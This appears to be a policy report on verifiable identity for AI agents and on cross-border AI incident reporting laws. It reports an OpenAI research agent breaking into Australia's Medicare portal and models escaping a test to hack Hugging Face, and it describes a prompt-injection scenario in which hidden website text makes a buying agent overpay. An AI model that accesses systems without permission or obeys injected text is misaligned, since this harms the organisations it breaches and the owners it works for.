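GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that may not represent GLEIF's official position, proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential below the person's credential. Ms Ito would sign it for an agent with its own pair of keys. The credential would list what the agent may do, how much it may spend, with whom it may deal and for how long.

Suppose Ms Ito authorises an agent to buy bearings from three named suppliers. On 10 March 2027 the agent contacts one of them, Castell, which is in another country and has never sold to Tarn. The agent sends a signed order for $18,000, along with its mandate and the rest of the chain. Castell's computer checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked any of the credentials, and compares the order with the mandate.

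| Term of the mandate | The order | Can Castell check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings only | Bearings | Yes |
| Three named suppliers | Castell is one of them | Yes |
| Up to $20,000 per order | $18,000 | Yes |
| Up to $50,000 in total | The agent has already spent $40,000 elsewhere | No |
| Valid until 31 March 2027 | 10 March 2027 | Yes |

The order would take the agent's total spending to $58,000, but Castell cannot know this. The working paper assigns such checks to a "policy engine", a separate program that checks changing facts, such as spending so far and current sanctions lists, just before each transaction. Tarn could run the engine itself or leave it to its bank, the payment network, a payment start-up or an identity provider such as GLEIF. The paper does not choose between them. If the engine checks only the payment and not the order, Castell may have shipped the bearings by the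 time the engine refuses the payment.

Showing Castell the mandate also weakens Tarn's bargaining position, because a supplier that sees a limit of $20,000 has little reason to charge $18,000. The paper mentions a cryptographic method that could prove an order is within the limit without revealing the limit.

Now suppose Ms Ito resigned on 8 March and Tarn had her credential revoked. If the new credential follows the rule for existing ones, every mandate she signed fails immediately. This is safe but inconvenient, because Tarn's agents cannot buy anything until someone else signs new mandates.

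Revocation works only if Castell's computer has the credential's current status. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if their statuses are already stored, and several seconds if the computer has to fetch each one. A few seconds hardly matter for an $18,000 order, but the paper also considers 28 million consumer purchases a day, its estimate for transactions such as taxi rides and groceries in the United States. A single server could check them all in less than a day using stored statuses, while fetching fresh ones would require thousands of servers to do the same work. Large companies will therefore probably store statuses for a while, and an agent could keep buying on a revoked mandate until they update them.

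The credential has no agreed format yet. There is also no standard way for a bank or supplier to receive and check the chain, and the paper concedes that the model cannot scale without one. The paper also leaves open whether an agent could pass part of its authority to another agent.

### What a valid mandate leaves out

An agent can stay within its mandate and still do something its owner never wanted. Suppose a supplier tricks Tarn's agent into paying ten times the normal price for bearings by hiding text on its website. If the order comes to less than $20,000, it passes every check in the table.

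The working paper describes a partial remedy from Terminal 3, a security company whose staff contributed to the paper. In this design, the AI model only makes plans, and a separate program holds the keys and enforces the limits. A manipulated model could not exceed those limits, but it could still make a bad purchase within them.

The mandate does not identify the model either. Tarn could switch to another developer's model and the credential would remain valid. The paper lists this as an open problem because there is no settled way to prove that the running agent is the one Ms Ito authorised. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, Kech (2026) writes that research on identifying models is promising but not yet used in production. Kech, who heads GLEIF, argues that companies should adopt GLEIF's credentials in the meantime.

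If a purchase goes wrong, the mandate would help Castell prove that Tarn had authorised the agent, but it would not settle whether Tarn can recover its loss from the model's developer. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, who took part in GLEIF's workshop on the subject, counted five parties to a typical agent payment: the customer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment start-up and the bank. Their obligations are unclear by default when a program starts the payment. GLEIF believes that existing law can assign responsibility and that the parties mainly lack evidence.

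Castell can refuse orders from an agent that carries no credential, but this does not stop such an agent from breaking into a computer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that a service dealing only with agents could demand identification, but that this would be harder for one that also deals with ordinary software. It adds that criminals could steal an agent's ID. A thief with the secret key of Tarn's agent could place orders in Tarn's name until Tarn noticed and revoked the mandate. The vLEI would therefore be more useful for identifying organisations that want to be recognised than for finding those that hide.

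### Identifying the agent itself

Academic researchers have mostly tried to identify the AI system instead of the organisation behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. It compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also lets people find information about other 747s. Anyone dealing with the system could look up the information attached to its ID. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where a system could have a large impact, for example when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

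Later proposals added detail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests using IDs to respond to incidents and to restrict the particular agent causing harm, much as an operating system can limit one program without shutting down the computer. South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish local identifiers, which work within one provider's system, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Linking the two would let an outsider's query reach the provider that can confirm the agent exists. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would include an agent's origin, capabilities and behaviour in its identity. If one agent creates another, the new agent would get its own ID with a verifiable link to its parent.

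The difference matters when several agents share a fault. Suppose Castell receives absurd orders from ten companies in one week, all from agents that run the same faulty model. Ten valid mandates would identify ten customers with no apparent connection. If each agent also had an ID linked to its model, Castell or a regulator could find the common cause and warn other users. The researchers' IDs would therefore be more useful for investigating the incident, though GLEIF's credential would be more useful for collecting payment.

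GLEIF reasonably objects to starting with the agent's identity. An agent combines a model, tools, data and rules, any of which can change, so it is hard to define when it has become a different agent. Agreeing on a standard could take years, whereas a company can already define what an agent may do on its behalf. But incident reports still need a model identifier. Developers could assign one to each released version of a model without solving the harder problem of identifying every running agent.

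The two approaches may also be combined in technical standards. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026) proposes a way to link agents to LEIs in internet traffic, including authorisation for a company to deploy an agent. The latest version, from October, is an individual's draft and expires in May 2027. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its existence does not show that internet standards bodies support it.

### Few signs of use so far

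In 2025 GLEIF added six qualified vLEI issuers, all in the Asia-Pacific region. Nord vLEI describes itself as the first European one. The number of organisations that hold a vLEI is harder to determine. In GLEIF's annual report, neither the chair nor the chief executive gives a figure.

Most of the projects that GLEIF describes are trials or prototypes. GLEIF and the IOTA Foundation, which develops blockchain technology, are exploring whether the LEI and vLEI could speed up customs checks and widen access to trade finance. A competition for software developers drew 110 entries. One of them, Agent-Anchor, lets a customer check during a call that a voice agent belongs to the company it claims to represent. Kech calls it a prototype. GLEIF's working paper outlines a pilot for supplier payments much like Tarn's, but this is still a concept.

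Regulators who accept the LEI do not automatically accept the vLEI. GLEIF's review of 2025 lists several new rules that require or recognise the LEI, but none that requires a vLEI. BIS's *Project Aperta* (2026) describes a prototype for sharing financial data across borders that the BIS developed with authorities from Brazil, Britain, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. GLEIF, a partner in the project, describes it as a demonstration of the LEI (GLEIF, 2026). The project is therefore weak evidence that these authorities would accept a vLEI, and even weaker evidence that they would accept one from an AI agent.

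XBRL's *GLEIF makes the case for a shared identity layer in digital markets* reports that the Payment & Clearing Association of China has called for "Know Your Agent" mechanisms. This suggests some official interest in a way to identify AI agents, which a competitor to the vLEI could also provide.

Independent assessments are scarce. XBRL International says it fully agrees with Kech, but does not say it has tested the system. In a United Nations working paper, *Organizational Identity for Cross-border Digital Trade*, Marin and Castellani (2025) examine how the vLEI could fit a UN model law on digital identity, but they wrote it partly on GLEIF's behalf. People from Terminal 3 and two other companies helped write GLEIF's paper on agents, which uses those companies' products as examples.

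A useful independent test would include attempts to obtain a credential by fraud and measurements of how quickly recipients learn of a revocation. No such test appears to be public. Until one is published, a regulator could accept vLEI signatures on AI incident reports but should probably confirm serious reports with the developer through another channel.

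## How AI developers report to governments in 2026

By December 2026, AI developers had to report serious incidents to authorities in the European Union and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a report to include an LEI, or a common code for the model, or an incident number that another authority would recognise. The laws also do not cover some serious events. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal in June 2026, probably none of them required the company to report it. Australia learned of the breach 83 days later, from an email to a public inbox.

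### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for high-risk systems, such as software used to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). In November 2025, the Commission published a template for the reports (Digital Policy Alert,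 *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*) and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Reports under the code must also identify the model involved, but they need not include an LEI.

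Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* notes shorter deadlines, again ten days for deaths and two days for damage to critical infrastructure.

The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In July it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Authorities will probably receive few Article 73 reports before then.

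Waiting for the missing AI standards will not in itself make reports easier to combine, because those standards concern how companies build and test their systems and do not cover how to describe an incident. The trouble with derivatives reports, which firms began filing before common standards existed, might be a reason to wait for standards that do.

One failure can fall under both articles. Suppose a Spanish company builds triage software on an American developer's model, and a fault in the model leads to a patient's death. The company reports to a Spanish authority under Article 73, and the developer reports to the AI Office under Article 55. The Act does not give the two reports a common number. The Commission's draft guidance on reporting would not link them either, because it covers only Article 73 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

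### What counts as an incident in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Both laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Further training counts towards the total. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for further training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and both laws cover the model.

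The text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and California's list is the same:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training has set) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
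- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

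These thresholds exclude many incidents. If an agent wiped a hospital chain's billing records and cost the chain $600 million without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the incident to either state unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the legal text published by Counsel Stack. In New York, it will have 72 hours after it decides that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

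New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report but do not face these fines.

### New York's register of developers

New York is also creating something like an LEI record. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This makes market access depend on registration, as the EU's "no LEI, no trade" rule does.

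Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what the statement must contain. A developer gives every name it does business under, its main address, its offices in New York, and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, which goes further than the LEI. A cloud company that owned a third of the developer would be listed, although it might not count as a parent in the LEI system. A publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50 percent or more, so the same cloud company would not be listed.

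The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. New York can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement or uncorrected false information. Most companies that let an LEI lapse face no such penalty, so the New York register is more likely to stay up to date than LEI records. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

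Illinois will require similar information every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires large developers to have an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois's law is the only one of the three state laws that requires developers' risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

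### Four items and no code

An incident report in California, New York or Illinois must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved a model that the developer was using internally. These requirements don't include the name of the model or the developer. The agencies can add fields to their forms, and would surely want to know who is reporting, but each can record the developer's identity in its own way.

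Suppose an agent made by Larkfield, a fictional developer, injures a patient in a New York hospital in March 2027. Larkfield reports the injury to both states and calls the model LF-4. The hospital also reports it to New York, as any member of the public may, but calls the software WardAssist, the reseller's name for it and the only one the hospital knows. The two states then have three reports of one incident, or four if Larkfield later sends New York an amended report, as the law allows.

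An official who read all four would probably notice the connection. Relying on that may be good enough with a handful of reports a year, but it would fail if there were thousands, or if no official were allowed to see them all.

California may pass reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but its law does not list foreign authorities. New York may share reports with "other governmental entities", but its law does not make clear whether these include foreign ones. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it.

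The next table compares these duties with the Hiroshima Process framework, a voluntary scheme.

| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California | New York | Hiroshima Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2025 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of the most capable models | Providers of the systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Organisations that volunteer |
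| **Subject of the report** | An incident | An incident | An incident | An incident | A company's practices |
| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident or widespread infringement | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Decision to take part |
| **Deadline** | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None |
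| **Recipient** | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | OECD, which publishes the report |
| **LEI or common model or incident code required by the rules** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **May go to a foreign authority** | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement | Not a named recipient | Unclear | Yes, because it is public |

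California and New York also collect information about companies and models. Normally every three months, large developers send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* directs developers to the same confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. That report does not have to include a model code either.

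California and New York keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised totals. California's yearly reports begin in 2027 and New York's in 2028, so there are no official counts yet.

### The OECD's two frameworks

The Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer standard questions about how they test their models, manage risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies' stated policies. But companies describe their general practices and do not report each incident as it happens, so the framework could not have alerted Australia to the Medicare breach.

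Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found few details of how the agreement works. It also looked for each company's own commitments to report serious incidents or notify governments. In November 2025 it found none from OpenAI, though the company did publish regular reports on people who misused its systems.

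The OECD's other project, a common framework for reporting AI incidents, also dates from 2025. It lists 29 kinds of information that an incident report might contain, so that countries can collect the same information. This resembles the work on common fields for derivatives, except that most countries have not yet started collecting AI reports. The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers incidents from news coverage.

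The clearest sign of uptake of the OECD framework comes from the European Commission, which published draft guidance and a template for Article 73 in September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). According to Freshfields, the Commission wants its monitoring to match the framework "wherever possible". This is a stated intention in a draft, and the duty it concerns will have little effect before December 2027. The California and New York laws do not mention the framework, and their four items cover only a small part of it.

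Even if every country adopted all 29 fields, two authorities would still need a shared code, as derivatives regulators did, to tell whether they had received reports of the same incident.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November 2026, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the agency and OpenAI dealt with the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

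OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The table below uses Australian dates. The entries for 22 September and for the call to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, come from the Guardian's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

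| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public about security flaws. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff see the email during a daily check. |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the flaw is real. |
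| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials have all been told. |
| 22 September | Services Australia asks OpenAI for details for the first time. |
| By 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has made the breach public. |

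The notice came 83 days after the breach. Some reports give 84 days because they count from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to the Australian date of the notice.

In its email, OpenAI wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or other personal information.

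The number of systems involved is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reached four government systems. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, describes the three besides Medicare as potentially compromised, and the tabled papers say the attempt on the health institute's data failed. An official counting AI incidents could reasonably record one breach, one breach and three attempts, or four incidents.

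Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the delay. He called it "fundamentally unacceptable", according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

### Where the 83 days went

For the first 54 days, or about two-thirds of the delay, OpenAI does not seem to have noticed what its agent had done. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It started the review because its models had escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

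OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before writing to Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met Altman early that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

A legal deadline could have shortened only these 29 days. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and California's 15-day limit had applied, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have heard by 15 August. Neither rule would have affected the first 54 days, because both deadlines start when the developer learns of the breach. Better monitoring of agents might have shortened the delay more than a stricter deadline.

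After the email arrived, word took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the main cyber security officials. The email went unread for a day and a half, and then a weekend followed. A named contact for AI incidents in each government could have prevented much of this delay. New York will have contacts at each large developer, but developers also need to know whom to call in other countries.

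An LEI would not have made a difference, because OpenAI knew whose agent it was and said so. A signed credential could have shown at once that the email was genuine, but staff would still have had to test the flaw.

### Which duties applied

SB 53 was in force in California, but the breach does not seem to fit any of its four categories of reportable incident. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published timeline does not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state officials had already decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

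New York's law, which sets the same threshold, had not taken effect. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models was in force, but it covers serious incidents such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It probably does not cover a breach of an Australian statistics portal by an agent that OpenAI used internally.

Australia had no dedicated AI law that would have required OpenAI to report the incident. Its criminal law may apply when an AI system gets into a computer without permission, as the law firm Sparke Helmore discusses in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, but a law against unauthorised access does not by itself require the intruder to report it. Australia's data breach scheme covers personal information and mainly places duties on the organisation that holds it, which in this case was Services Australia. OpenAI had also found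 no sign that its agent accessed such information.

Services Australia's own record shows that a duty to report does not guarantee prompt reporting. It notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between the 2018–19 and 2024–25 financial years. In 117 of these cases, it did so 50 days or more after learning of the breach, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI had no clear duty to report but did so faster, in 29 days.

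### Proposals since the breach

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for the law. A reporting duty in that law would need a lower threshold than California's to cover another breach like this one. It would also need to apply to developers without an office in Australia, perhaps through the local companies that resell their models.

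By 24 August 2026, OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach at least 12 days before that date, and Australia did not learn of it until 17 days after. The request is therefore weak evidence of how readily the company would report without a rule.

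Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that required transparency is the right place to start. The two hacks do not settle that argument, but they show a weakness in the lighter approach. A transparency law is supposed to produce evidence for later rules, and SB 53 did not require reports of the events that prompted calls to change it.

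*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly supports SB 53 as a first step but recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also predicts that many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Current American state laws do not provide for such reports.

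In early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed any of the three major proposals before it: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might hear of a breach before the company decided to report it, but they could not have reported the Medicare breach while OpenAI was unaware of it.

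A federal reporting rule could reduce duplication, because California and New York may each let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. New York would still require a copy of every report sent to the federal government, which California's law does not. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also matched the state's rules on risk assessment and audits. A developer might therefore still have to report one incident to several American authorities, with no common number to connect the reports.

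## A shared AI incident record, and where the financial model stops applying

A shared ID number would link reports of the same AI incident, but authorities would also have to agree on how to record who made the model, which version failed and how much harm the failure caused. The LEI can identify the companies involved, while models and incidents need new codes, and developers disagree about how to measure what a model can do. A basic system could probably start within two or three years, though it would miss many models that people download and modify.

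### Three reports of one failure

This illustration reuses Larkfield, the invented developer, and no authority keeps a record like the one below.

Larkfield Inc. is an American company. Its British subsidiary, Larkfield Research, trains the model LF-4 in a rented data centre in Norway. Brightward, an Irish firm, trains LF-4 further on hospital records and sells the result as WardAssist, which suggests drug doses. In June 2028 a faulty update makes WardAssist confuse micrograms with milligrams. Two patients in Dublin suffer serious injuries, one in Toronto dies, and three authorities receive reports.

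| | Ireland | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Brightward | The Toronto hospital | Larkfield Inc. |
| Software | WardAssist 2.3 | WardAssist | LF-4 |
| Date | 13 June | 12 June | 15 June |
| Harm | Two patients injured | One patient dead | Three patients harmed |
| Severity | "Serious" | "Level 4" | Blank |

Anyone who simply adds these up will count three incidents and six victims. A shared record of the incident might look like this.

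| Field | Entry | Can an LEI fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield Research | Yes |
| Parent | Larkfield Inc. | Yes, if the parent has an LEI |
| Model and version | WardAssist 2.3, adapted from LF-4 version 2 | No, this needs model codes |
| Adapter | Brightward | Yes |
| Deployers | The two hospitals | Yes, if they have LEIs |
| Incident number | Brightward's LEI plus a serial number | Partly |
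| Severity | One death, two serious injuries | No, this needs agreed categories |
| Time of first harm | 13 June 2028, 00:30 UTC | No, but a date standard exists |

The developer field contains Larkfield Research's LEI because that company trained the model and presumably has the training records. Its public LEI record gives British addresses and does not mention Norway. This hardly matters in an overdose case, but it would matter to an official checking how much computing power Larkfield had used.

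The parent company can be identified from the LEI system's relationship data. The incident record should store the code of the company that was the parent in June 2028, because if another company buys Larkfield Research in 2029, anyone who looks up the subsidiary afterwards will find the new owner.

The model field needs two codes, one for WardAssist 2.3 and one for the version of LF-4 it runs on. Larkfield and Brightward could each generate a long random code for every version they release and publish a file linking that code to their own LEI. Without a recorded link between the two models, a computer could not tell that the American report about LF-4 was related to WardAssist.

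Hospitals may well have no LEI, so the record should also accept a number from a national register.

The record contains counts of deaths and injuries instead of a severity grade, so authorities with different thresholds could use the same record. An authority that investigates any death would act on this incident, while one with a threshold of 50 casualties would not.

The dates in the first table differ partly because of time zones. The first overdose in Dublin happened at 1.30 a.m. on 13 June, and the one in Toronto happened 15 minutes later, at 8.45 p.m. on 12 June local time. Larkfield gave the date it learned of the problem. A useful record would have separate fields for when the harm happened, when each company found out and when it reported, since the Medicare breach showed that most of a delay can come before anyone notices.

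### Joining the reports

As with derivatives trades, one organisation generates the incident number and the others copy it. Brightward files first, on the morning of 14 June, and sends its number to Larkfield and to every hospital that uses WardAssist 2.3. Larkfield includes the number in its own report the next day, so a computer can link those two reports immediately.

The Toronto hospital files an hour after Brightward, before anyone there has read the message, and creates its own number. But WardAssist displays its model code on screen, and the hospital has copied it into the report. A computer finds two reports with the same model code and nearly the same time, and flags them as a probable match. Officials in Ireland and Canada then check that both hospitals saw the same fault. They keep Brightward's number and mark the Toronto hospital's as a duplicate that points to it, so the Toronto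 paperwork still leads to the right record.

The officials also need a rule for what counts as one incident. They could treat a single fault in a single version as one incident, however many people it harms, and list the harm by country under it. The total is then three victims, because the three Larkfield reported are already counted. If an inquest later finds that the Toronto patient died of something else, officials can split the record again.

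Engineers might find that the fault was in LF-4 rather than in Brightward's update. Officials could then search for every registered model adapted from LF-4 version 2 and warn the companies that sell them. Preventing further incidents in this way may be the best reason to have model codes, since it does more good than counting incidents correctly.

To do all this, the authorities would need to exchange only the codes, times and casualty counts. Patients' details and Larkfield's technical explanation could stay with the authority that received them.

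### Applying the readiness test

The DGI rates a statistic's readiness by whether it has an agreed method, a reporting template and source data. The next table applies the same test to five things governments might want to know about AI. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Item | Method | Template | Source data | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer identity | The LEI standard | The LEI record | Company registers | High |
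| Training compute | Counts of operations | None agreed | Developers' own logs | Moderate |
| Incidents | None agreed, since thresholds differ | The OECD's common framework | Reports in a few jurisdictions | Moderate |
| Model capability | None agreed | None agreed | Test results | Low |
| Deployed agents | None agreed | None agreed | Some providers' logs | Low |

Identity's high score means only that governments face no technical barrier to asking developers for an LEI. Several DGI statistics also scored high, yet no economy has closed the gap for any of them.

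Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. California and New York count it in arithmetic operations, while companies tend to plan in chip-hours. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so reaching the states' threshold of 10²⁶ would take about 69 million chip-hours. Chips twice as fast would take half as many hours. A report in chip-hours therefore can't be compared with the threshold unless it also names the chip.

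The most detailed template so far is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies log all the compute they use. Each entry would give the chip-hours, chip type, kind of work, user and model. A company would then publish totals, such as the share of its compute used to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

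Their totals depend on what counts as work on capabilities. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that deliberately counts too much, because a company could otherwise relabel its research to escape a limit. That bias suits a limit on AI progress better than it suits a statistic, because the published share would be too high by an unknown amount.

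Deployed agents are harder to count than any of the others. Suppose a company starts one agent at noon, that agent creates 40 helpers, and all of them finish by 12:10. An official could record 41 agents, one agent, or none if the count is done at midnight. A count of organisations that let agents spend money or change computer systems would be easier to define and perhaps more useful.

### The perplexity dispute

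In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to measure a model's capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, averaged over the whole text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

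On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that the test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of its training data.

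Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

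Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw several problems with using it as a limit.

One problem is that the two companies' figures are not comparable, because each tests its models on its own code. The loan under two rules raised the same problem, but here neither company can show the other its test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that developers also split text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one developer's software splits the passage into 12 fragments and the other's into 15, their average losses per fragment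 are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

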